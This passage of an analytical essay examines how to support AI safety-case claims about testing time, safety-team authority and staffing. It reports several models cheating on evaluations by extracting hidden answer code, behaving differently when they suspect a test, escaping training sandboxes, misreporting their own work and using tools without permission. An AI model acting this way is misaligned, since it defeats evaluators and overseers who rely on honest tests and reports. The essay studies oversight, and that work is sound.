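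Microsoft objected to some of this while the Code was still a draft. Its two-page position paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, argued that giving external evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, compute and "non-restrictive" access would "go far beyond the still-evolving norms". Developers at the time gave selected assessors access under strict guidelines. The attribution to Microsoft is based on the German Lobbyregister's entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), which records that the company's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry in Berlin on 10 February 2025.

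Microsoft was probably right about the norms, but norms reflect what developers were willing to grant and are not evidence of how long a test takes. Microsoft's alternatives, such as bug bounties and outside research after release, can find real problems, but too late to support a decision to release.

Microsoft also made a stronger objection. The second draft would have had companies commit a set percentage of engineering hours, and Microsoft warned that this could lock in current methods instead of rewarding better ones. A set number of days has the same problem, since a team with good tools may learn more in ten days than a poorly equipped one learns in thirty. The final appendices on evaluation omit the percentage and the phrase "non-restrictive", and call for "adequate" access instead.

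### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarizes that report, adds that some researchers at OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI said it was still prioritizing safety through automated tools and tests of "near final" models. As reported by City AM, this reply describes the kind of testing but doesn't address the time allowed for it. A safety case author would have to check both the automated tools and the tests of near-final models, because automated tests may miss what people find and a near-final model may differ from the one on sale.

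That report covers only one company during one spring. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks, or about 20 working days, before its release in August 2025. So at least one developer could give an outside evaluator roughly the period in the Code's example in the same year that Microsoft called such demands excessive.

Evaluators' own statements from 2026 are less exact. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the models, reasoning traces and setup guide that OpenAI provided, but does not give a number of days. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an "assessment window" from 16 February to 16 March. That is again about 20 working days, but it covers four developers, and the term may refer to the period that the findings describe rather than the days spent testing. Apollo says only "shortly before". None of the three statements shows how long a tester had with a particular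 model.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give federal testers access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gave access two days before launch would not obviously fall short. The White House finalized a testing framework by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text was still confidential. OpenAI said it had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Companies don't have to publish the results or even confirm that they took part. A developer's claim that the government reviewed its model is therefore weak evidence unless the developer can add when the testers had access and what they did with it.

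Anthropic has recently announced two delays that a careless author could mistake for testing time. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, gives the delay as at least six weeks, to be extended if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic is using the time to improve security and alignment, and has moved staff to that work. Because the delay comes before the new model exists, it may support a claim that Anthropic had better protections in place when training began, but it does not count as time spent testing the model.

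The other delay comes after training. If a model advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for 14 days in research aimed at making later models more capable. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur (2026) reports that security, alignment and safety work is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and that Amodei wants a law requiring a delay of 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward the legislation he proposes.

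Testers could use those two weeks, or ten working days, which is half the period in the Code's example. But the rule as Anthropic has described it restricts only one use of the model and does not require anyone to run a test. Anthropic may also be using the model for internal safety projects during the 14 days. A safety case could cite the rule to support the narrow claim that a new model did not help build its successor for two weeks, but it would need separate evidence for any claim about testing.

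Critics have mostly asked whether the delays are long enough to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He expects the waiting period to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Both are judging the pace of the whole field, but a period too short to slow the field might still be long enough for a given set of tests.

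Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) makes the more useful criticism for a safety case, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blog does find one piece of support for the delay in Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October, which had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk. Any developer that wants credit for a delay could avoid the problem by giving an outside assessor the original schedule before changing it.

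### Showing that the time was enough

Testers can spend their time on a model and still lack an answer, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. But the model cheated on more of METR's tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

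| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals on software and research tasks, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. More days with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, and a safety case that reported only the evaluation's length would not have shown this.

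An argument that testers had enough time can start from a plan. Before testing begins, the testers list the tests that the technical claims need and estimate how long each will take, including time for repairs and repeats. Afterwards, they record which tests they finished and what they would have tried next. If the plan needed 26 days and the testers had 20, somebody should explain the six-day shortfall. A weakness of this approach is that the plan leaves out any tests that nobody thought of.

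Open-ended testing, in which people try to break the model by whatever means they can think of, needs a different measure. One candidate is the rate at which new kinds of failure are still turning up. Suppose four Larkmoor testers each run five sessions a day, so that they complete 400 sessions in 20 working days. They sort the failures into types, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a web page. Twelve types have appeared in exactly one session each. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next session will find a new type:

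P(new type) ≈ N₁ / n = 12 / 400 = 3%

Here *N₁* is the number of types seen in exactly one session and *n* is the number of sessions. The formula works because session 401 should be about as likely to reveal a new type as the last of the 400 sessions in a random order. That last session contains a type absent from the other 399 only if it has one of the 12 one-off types. If those types came from 12 different sessions, the chance of this is 12 in 400. If a single session produced two of them, the estimate is slightly too high. Types that appeared many times may be serious, but they don't enter the formula.

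Larkmoor tests for another 20 days. By session 800, most of the types that had appeared only once have appeared again, and only four types have still been seen just once. The estimate is now 4/800, or 0.5%. If Larkmoor had decided beforehand to test until the estimate fell below 1%, the first 20 days with four testers would not have been enough.

The estimate is rough because the counts are small. If the number of one-off types follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare events usually do, a count of 12 fits a true average of about 6 to 21, which puts the chance between 1.6% and 5.2%. For a count of four, the range is about 0.1% to 1.3%, so even 800 sessions don't quite establish that the figure is below 1%. Half a percent isn't obviously small either, because if a million customer sessions resembled the test sessions, about 5,000 would contain a kind of failure that no tester had seen.

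The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but they seldom are, because a tester who finds a trick tends to try it again. If Larkmoor's testers follow session 400 with eight sessions that only confirm eight of the one-off failures, *N₁* drops from 12 to 4, and the estimate falls from 3% to 4/408, about 1%, even though they have tested nothing new. Larkmoor should therefore log confirmations separately and leave them out of both *N₁* and the session count.

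A model that recognizes tests poses a more serious problem. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, failures that occur only with real users never appear in any test session, so no formula can count them and extra days of ordinary testing don't reveal them. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR also warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them, and that outsiders cannot rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

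The estimate also depends on how testers sort failures. If they merge similar failures into broad types, they will have fewer one-off types and a lower estimate, so somebody should settle the types, or at least the rules for creating them, before testing starts. The estimate also treats all types alike, whether the next new one is a rude joke or working instructions for a nerve agent.

Most of these faults lower the estimate, so a high estimate is good evidence that testing stopped too early, but a low one is only modest evidence that testing went on long enough. An author should present the estimate alongside the completed plan and the testers' own account, rather than rely on it alone to support the claim.

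### Defeaters specific to time

Developers sometimes change a model after testing it, often for a good reason. For example, testers find 30 failures, engineers retrain the model to remove them, and the company releases a version that nobody has tested. The retraining may have introduced new failures or taught the model to hide the old ones. A reader can check whether the released version was tested by comparing its checkpoint identifier and filter version numbers with those in the test records. If only a filter changed, repeating the safeguard tests may be enough. If the model itself was trained further, the author should assume that the count of testing days starts again, unless somebody can argue that particular results still apply. The Good-Turing count also starts again, because the earlier sessions sampled a different model.

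Late access is harder to spot, because testers may get the main model on time but wait for something else they need. If a tester gets the model on day 1 and its written reasoning on day 17, a claim about deception rests on the last few days of testing. Access logs will show the delay if they record each item separately. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, might avoid some of these waits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November.

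Managers may also drop tests to meet a date. A test that nobody ran leaves no entry in the log, so the log will look complete until someone compares it with the dated plan. Some omissions are sensible, for instance when an easier test has already answered the question, so the record should give the reason for each one and name the person who decided. If the reason is the launch date, the author should withdraw or narrow the claim the test was meant to support. The plans and logs are worth keeping, because it takes records from more than one release to see whether test periods are shrinking.

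Finally, a company may count automated testing as if it were human testing. A program can send a model 10,000 prompts overnight, but if they are all variations on one trick, the company learns only about that trick. A person who nearly succeeds will usually change approach and try again. The gap has narrowed now that AI agents can also adapt their attacks, and automation may well be better for routine checks, since human testers get bored. But a developer should have to show that the two are equivalent. It could run both on the same checkpoint and see how many of the human testers' failure types the automated system finds unaided. Without such a comparison, the safety case should report human days and automated runs separately.

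Larkmoor's reviewer rewrites the first claim to address these problems. The 20 working days now start when the testers have working access to the final checkpoint, with and without its safeguards, and to everything else in the test plan. They end at the release decision, and the count restarts if anyone retrains the model. A companion claim is that the testing is sufficient, meaning that the testers have completed the plan, apart from listed exceptions, and their estimated chance of finding a new failure type in the next session is below 1%. On the figures above, four testers would need more than 20 days to meet that standard. Larkmoor can hire more testers, provided they don't just repeat the existing testers' methods, or it can delay the launch.

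## Claims about the safety team's authority

Larkmoor's second claim is that the safety lead can hold a release and that only the board can overrule her, in writing. This should prevent a model from going on sale despite alarming test results, which could otherwise happen even if testers had all the time they needed. The claim is more precise than saying that the safety team "has authority over releases", which could describe at least four arrangements.

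The safety team may have only the power to advise, which leaves executives free to ignore it. It may have a right to be heard, so that nobody can decide before the team has given its view. It may have the power to hold a release until somebody more senior lifts the hold. Or the hold may bind even the chief executive, who has to persuade the board to lift it. A company can also give the team one of these powers over releases and a weaker one, or none, over training and internal use.

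*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on OpenAI's safety policy, uses the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate the difference between advising against a decision and being able to stop it. Engineers could advise against the launch but had no veto, and the people who decided were under political pressure. The essay proposes requiring four separate groups to approve any risky deployment and giving each of them a "big red button" for emergencies.

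### What the documents grant

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only make "expert recommendations", while the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, is responsible for "making all final decisions". Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI therefore doesn't guarantee that the group will be consulted, though leadership presumably consults it in nearly every case.

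The board's Safety and Security Committee has gained formal authority since OpenAI (2024) announced it. At first it made recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its members. In a progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit that October, Delaware's attorney general obtained a stronger commitment. According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can "require mitigation measures", including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

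The committee can hold back a release over the chief executive's objection. It also oversees development, but the Delaware commitment lists only releases as something it can halt and does not clearly let it stop a training run. This matters because the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

The committee's independence also depends on who sits on it. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes the boards of the nonprofit and the new corporation as identical except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who leads the committee and serves only on the nonprofit's board. The other directors could therefore review, for the nonprofit, a launch they had supported at the corporation. But Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that the corporation's directors are legally required to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial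 interests, when they decide safety questions.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in a comparison of eight developers. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made go/no-go decisions together. If both had to agree, the officer could hold a release against the chief executive's wishes, but if the chief executive's view prevailed in a disagreement, the officer had only a right to be heard. The decisions then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The institute uses the word "escalate" for this step, which leaves open whether either body could refuse. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so anyone writing a safety case would have to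 check these details against the current text.

Google DeepMind's commitment uses a stronger verb but is less clear about who must act. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the commitment that, when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils will review and approve the response plan. Required approval can be withheld, but "such as" leaves unclear which council must give it, and the approval covers the response plan rather than the release itself. The wording comes from version 2.0 of a framework that has since reached version 3.0.

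| Body | Operative words | Power this supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | "makes expert recommendations" | To advise |
| OpenAI's board | "may reverse a decision" | To overrule the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | "require mitigation measures", including a halt | To hold a release against the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | Decides with the chief executive | To be heard, and perhaps to hold |
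| Anthropic's board and trust (version 2.2) | Decisions "escalate" to them | To be heard |
| Google DeepMind's councils (version 2.0) | "reviewed and approved" | To hold a response plan, if approval is compulsory |

Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, in the institute's paraphrase, requires signatories to "base go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model on whether they deem its systemic risks acceptable. This covers more stages than OpenAI's commitment to Delaware, but it lets the company choose who judges whether the risks are acceptable. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to "define, assign and document" responsibility for risk at every level. A committee or independent body must oversee risk management, at least one member of management must support and monitor it, and someone such as a head of internal audit must provide assurance that the process is adequate.

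None of those verbs implies that anyone has a veto. A company could follow both measures with a safety lead who only advises, as long as whoever decides finds the risk acceptable. Compliance with the Code is therefore evidence that somebody is responsible for the decision, but a claim of stop authority needs further evidence.

### Records, pay and tenure

The best evidence that a safety team can hold a release is a hold that someone senior wanted to lift. If Larkmoor's safety lead holds a release that is already late for other reasons, the company loses nothing and a reader learns little about the lead's authority. A hold that makes the company lose a signed contract is much better evidence.

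An overruling can also support the claim, if the person who overruled the hold recorded the reasons. It shows that executives had to go through the process, and a reader can judge whether the reasons were sound. A log with ten holds and no overrulings is hard to interpret, because the safety lead may impose holds only when she already knows the executives agree. In its framework, OpenAI commits to recording the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The framework includes no similar commitment to record why leadership rejected a recommendation, though OpenAI does commit to publishing its reasoning for major deployments.

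A reader should also find out who can punish the person with the power. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and may renew members' one-year terms. A member who opposes a launch that leadership favours may soon need the same executives to reappoint them. That is a reason to discount unanimous approvals somewhat, though no published evidence shows that OpenAI has removed a member for objecting.

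OpenAI's September guidelines for training would change some of this. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that several senior leaders would review the safety case for a training run, and that each of them, including the head of safety, should be able to veto it. The leaders in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would give the head of safety some power over training, which the Preparedness Framework does not. According to the report, OpenAI has begun to implement the recommendations, but the report does not explain whether the chief executive could override a veto or who would review the head of safety's performance.

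Former staff can supply evidence that official records lack. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's launches. In The Atlantic, he described the company's culture as "broken" after he left. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his view that the company moves from launch to launch without the care he thinks is needed. His account doesn't establish that anybody overruled a hold, but it is a good reason to ask for the log.

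Larkmoor's evidence might look like this. In two years the safety lead has imposed three holds. One lasted nine days and lost the company a customer, one lasted two days, and the board lifted the third after writing a page of reasons. The board sets her pay, and the chief executive cannot dismiss her without a board vote.

### Three decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI made three decisions in August and September 2026 that an author might cite as proof of a strong safety team.

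In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy while it hardened its research systems and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two causes: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

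The published accounts attribute the August decision to the company and do not name the person who made it. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, warned that teams could not resume their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. This is decent evidence that the requirements were binding on OpenAI's researchers, but it does not show whether Glaese could have imposed them if Altman had objected.

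The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reported in November. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards (InfoCom). Stopping under those conditions is evidence that the executives would put safety ahead of their competitive position. But a company that has had two escapes in a few months has plenty of reasons to stop, whatever powers its safety team has. Again, nobody has published an account of who proposed the pause and who, if anyone, opposed it.

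The public record is slightly more detailed on the third decision, which was to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, attributed the cancellation to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was dishonest with users about what it had and had not done more often than its predecessor. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

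The safety staff found a problem, and the release did not happen. But Altman described the decision on CNBC as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A product manager might have cancelled a model that misreports its own work, even at a company with no safety team. If everybody wanted to cancel the release, the decision doesn't show what would have happened if only the safety team had wanted to cancel it.

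All three decisions are therefore better evidence of the executives' priorities than of the team's authority. Hatheway (2026) made a similar point months earlier in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model over cyber risks. Hatheway accepts that many people saw this as responsible, but argues that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives, and that a system that depends on who is chief executive is not a safety regime.

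This is somewhat unfair to safety teams that succeed by persuasion. A team with real authority may seldom need to use it, and OpenAI's executives may have agreed because their staff made a good case. An assessor could check by asking when each group took its position and when the executives decided. The decision would support a claim about authority if the advisory group recommended a halt on Monday, the sales team argued for shipping on Tuesday and the release stopped on Wednesday, but not if the executives had decided before the advisory group met.

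### The power to rewrite the rule

A chief executive who cannot lift a hold may still be able to change the rule that allows holds. This is the hardest defeater to answer, because every record of past holds can be accurate even if the company has since abolished the power to impose them.

At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the normal decision process. Leadership therefore decides on changes to the rules as well as on releases, and the board can reverse its decisions. The company's newer Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, has a separate update procedure overseen by the legal department. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", wording that does not require the committee's approval. OpenAI publishes changes within 30 days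 after an update, so an outside reader could rely on a repealed rule for up to a month.

The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework directs OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical capabilities. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new security standards while much other work stayed paused.

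A safety case that cited the "halt" clause in July would have relied on a rule that OpenAI was rewriting by the middle of August, just as the rule began to constrain the company. OpenAI can fairly reply that it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* also notes that much of the document dated back to 2023. The new security standards may also have been the controls that the old rule required.

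The 2025 version had itself loosened an earlier rule that OpenAI would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised policy allowed OpenAI to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it remains more protective than the rival. Experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

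Early safety policies generally set conditions for halting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three policies that provided for stopping development and deployment if a developer's protections were inadequate. Anthropic had pledged to pause development in that situation, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

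Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence over how the technology turns out. Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, since a company with a comfortable lead would lose little by stopping anyway. Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would not make the world safer, but for a safety case the critics have the stronger argument. The claim that "development will stop if safeguards are inadequate" does not hold if the developer will stop only when it is also well ahead.

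Nine months later Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining, though no such pledge required it. A company can evidently pause without a rule, but a safety case author cannot cite a voluntary pause that has not yet happened.

An author can claim that changing a rule takes longer than a release decision and needs different people. The author can't make the rule permanent, and shouldn't want to, because some rules turn out to be bad. Larkmoor could add a claim that only the board can change the hold rule, with 60 days' notice to the safety lead and the outside assessor, and that no change applies to a model already in testing. OpenAI's commitment to Delaware has some of this protection, because OpenAI made it to a public official who can object if OpenAI drops it.

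### NASA after Columbia

NASA has tried to keep the power to waive safety requirements away from the people responsible for delivering launches. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003 because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The shuttle programme's managers had to meet its schedule and budget, but could also waive its technical requirements.

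In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. In an AI company with the same arrangement, an executive who wanted to ship a model could not waive a failed test or cut the budget of the person who objected.

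NASA kept part of this arrangement. It first set up the authority under its chief engineer, but by 2007 it had moved most of the work into the engineering organizations of its field centres. Those organizations also supply engineers to the programmes, so the separation was weaker than the board had proposed. But NASA kept a formal distinction between the people who run a project and the technical authorities who can challenge them, and it still funds those authorities separately from the projects.

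A decision in 2006 shows the limits of this power. At the readiness review for the second shuttle flight after the accident, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because they were still worried about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged, so foam threatened the vehicle more than the people. The two officials recorded their objections and did not appeal, and the shuttle returned safely.

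The safe landing doesn't prove Griffin was right, because even risky launches usually succeed. But NASA had a recorded objection, a named person who accepted the risk, and reasons that outsiders could dispute. Its technical officials clearly had the right to be heard by the head of the agency, but not the power to stop a launch he had approved. An AI developer with the same arrangement could truthfully claim that its safety team has a right to be heard, and would have better evidence for that claim than any of the published frameworks provide.

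### A power nobody has used

Suppose Larkmoor's safety lead had never imposed a hold. The log would be empty whether no release had deserved one, engineers had fixed problems early because they knew she would stop the launch, or she had learned not to try.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Let *q* be the chance that a release deserves a hold when it reaches the final decision, and let *n* be the number of releases. If the safety lead has real authority and uses it whenever she should, the chance of an empty log is

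P(no holds) = (1 − q)ⁿ

With eight releases and *q* at 10%, the chance of an empty log is about 43% if her authority is real and 100% if it exists only on paper. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of real authority at 0.43 / (0.43 + 1), or about 30%. This result depends on *q*, which the log does not record. If engineers fix nearly everything beforehand and *q* is only 1%, the chance of an empty log under real authority rises to 92%, and the reader ends up at 48%, close to the 50% they started with.

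Reviewing past objections can help show whether they influence releases. An assessor searches test reports, messages and meeting notes for every case in which somebody wrote, before the decision, that a release should wait, then finds out what happened next. Suppose Larkmoor had five such cases. It delayed the launch by a few days in two, removed a feature in two, and went ahead without answering the objection in one. The first four suggest that objections influence releases even when nobody imposes a formal hold. Whoever approved the fifth release should explain why it went ahead. The assessor should choose the cases from the raw records, because a list from management may leave out the fifth.

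If there are no near-decisions to review, the company can run an exercise. The chair of the board and the outside assessor could arrange for the safety lead to place a one-day hold on a real but minor release, without warning the people who run the launch. They would see whether the release system actually stops, whether somebody finds a way around the hold, and whether the chief executive rings the safety lead to complain. (How fast engineers can stop a model that is already running is a separate matter.)

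OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among the changes in its 2025 framework, saying it was shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming of its safeguards. Red-teaming doesn't test whether anybody can stop a launch, though it may well be a better way than drills to test a filter.

An exercise, such as a one-day hold on a minor product, can show that the mechanism works and that staff recognize the safety lead's right to use it. But because such a hold costs little, it can't show that the board would support her through a six-week hold on the company's main product while a competitor is taking its customers. If Larkmoor has only exercises to cite, it should limit its claim to holds about as long and costly as those it has tried.

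## Claims about staffing and computing resources

A safety lead who can hold a release still needs people to run the tests and read the alerts, and enough computing power for both. Larkmoor's third claim was that five trained responders staff one round-the-clock alert post. A claim that the company employs 60 people on safety would sound more impressive but be much less informative.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers lists 20 to 30 technical staff on the safety teams of Z.ai, a Chinese company. These teams include the post-training team, which turns a raw model into a usable product, so some of these staff may spend most of their week making the model more helpful. Z.ai's teams prefer not to disclose their mission and scope. The count would also stay the same if a new graduate replaced the only person who understood the monitoring system.

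A safety case needs claims about functions, meaning jobs that somebody has to do for another claim to hold. For each function, the author states what the people doing it must be able to do and the minimum number of people it needs. If the function requires computing resources, the author also states how much the company reserves for it.

### The nuclear baseline

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), attaches 36 standard conditions to every site licence. The last requires the licence holder to maintain enough money and staff to run the site safely. ONR's *LC 36* explains this condition to inspectors.

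The licensee shows what "adequate" means for its site in a document called the nuclear baseline. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) requires it to identify the roles that matter to nuclear safety and plan how it will fill them in the medium and long term. The baseline covers both the number of people and the competence each role needs. ONR also defines a "minimum staff complement", the number of qualified workers who must be present at all times for safe operation and emergency response. This is usually much smaller than the number the licensee must employ. For example, Larkmoor's alert post has a complement of one but needs five people to fill it.

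Licence Condition 36 also covers reorganizations. A licensee that wants to merge two departments or cut a team must first grade the change by its safety significance. The grade reflects what could go wrong if managers planned or carried out the change badly, so even a merger expected to go smoothly can get a high grade. The licensee must then justify the safety of the change in writing, which in practice means showing who will perform each baseline function afterwards, that they will be competent before the present holders leave, and how the licensee will notice if the new arrangement isn't working. ONR inspectors judge whether these controls are good enough, and ONR can order a licensee to halt a change.

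Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to list everything its preparedness team did and name who would take over each task before disbanding the team. It may have done so privately.

An AI developer could adopt the list, the grading and the written justification immediately, but it can't give itself a regulator with ONR's power to stop a reorganization. If a developer grades its own reorganizations, a manager in a hurry has a reason to give every one the lowest grade. An outside assessor who reviewed a sample of the grades would help, but would not have ONR's power.

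Nuclear staffing also changes slowly. ONR issued its current guide to baselines in January 2025 and does not plan to review it until July 2029. By then, an AI developer will have released many models, some needing functions that nobody has thought of yet. There is no accepted qualification for judging whether a model is scheming, so developers have to test their staff's competence themselves. The nuclear industry's own guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), is 81 pages long, and a company that reorganizes every few months would probably ignore such a detailed process. It would do better with a short list of functions whose loss would leave a claim in the safety case unsupported.

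The nuclear condition covers money and people, and the EU Code adds computing. Under Measure 8.2, as the institute paraphrases it, the people to whom a company assigns responsibility for systemic risk should get appropriate human, financial and computational resources, and access to information. The measure sets no minimum, so "appropriate" needs a baseline as much as "adequate" does.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written largely to show how a company might follow the Code, has a section for resource allocation. It would also require the company to repeat its full risk assessment if the assumptions behind its decision to accept a risk changed materially. A developer that had listed its staffing among those assumptions would have to repeat the assessment after a large enough reorganization, while one that had not could overlook the change.

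### What the published figures leave out

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and they said the team never received close to that amount. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and the company disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

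According to one of the sources, nobody settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, a team that had received almost nothing after ten months had no grounds for complaint yet.

Another problem was that OpenAI promised a share of the computing it had "secured to date" in July 2023, and it kept buying chips after that. If a company promises safety work 5% of its present computing every year for four years, and its total triples annually, it can keep the promise while safety work's share of the total falls from 5% in the first year to 1.7%, 0.6% and then 0.2%. OpenAI also reassessed compute budgets every quarter, so its four-year promise depended on a series of three-month decisions.

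Anthropic's chief executive announced a recent staffing figure in the same essay as the delay to pretraining. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes them as "more than 100 additional technical employees".

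Giving up senior engineers is expensive, so the move is decent evidence of Anthropic's priorities. It is weaker evidence for a staffing claim because these accounts don't include:

- how many technical staff Anthropic has, or how many already worked on safety
- how the 100 divide among four quite different kinds of work
- whether they will stay after January, when Anthropic plans to start training again
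- who has taken over the work they left.

The last omission could affect safety as well as products. Mathur also reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, which sounds like work for the teams that are losing people. Under the nuclear approach, Anthropic would grade a transfer into safety work like any other change, because it could leave a gap somewhere else. The people who transfer may also need time to learn the work. An engineer who built the training system could help monitor it within a week, but might take months to learn to judge evidence about deception well.

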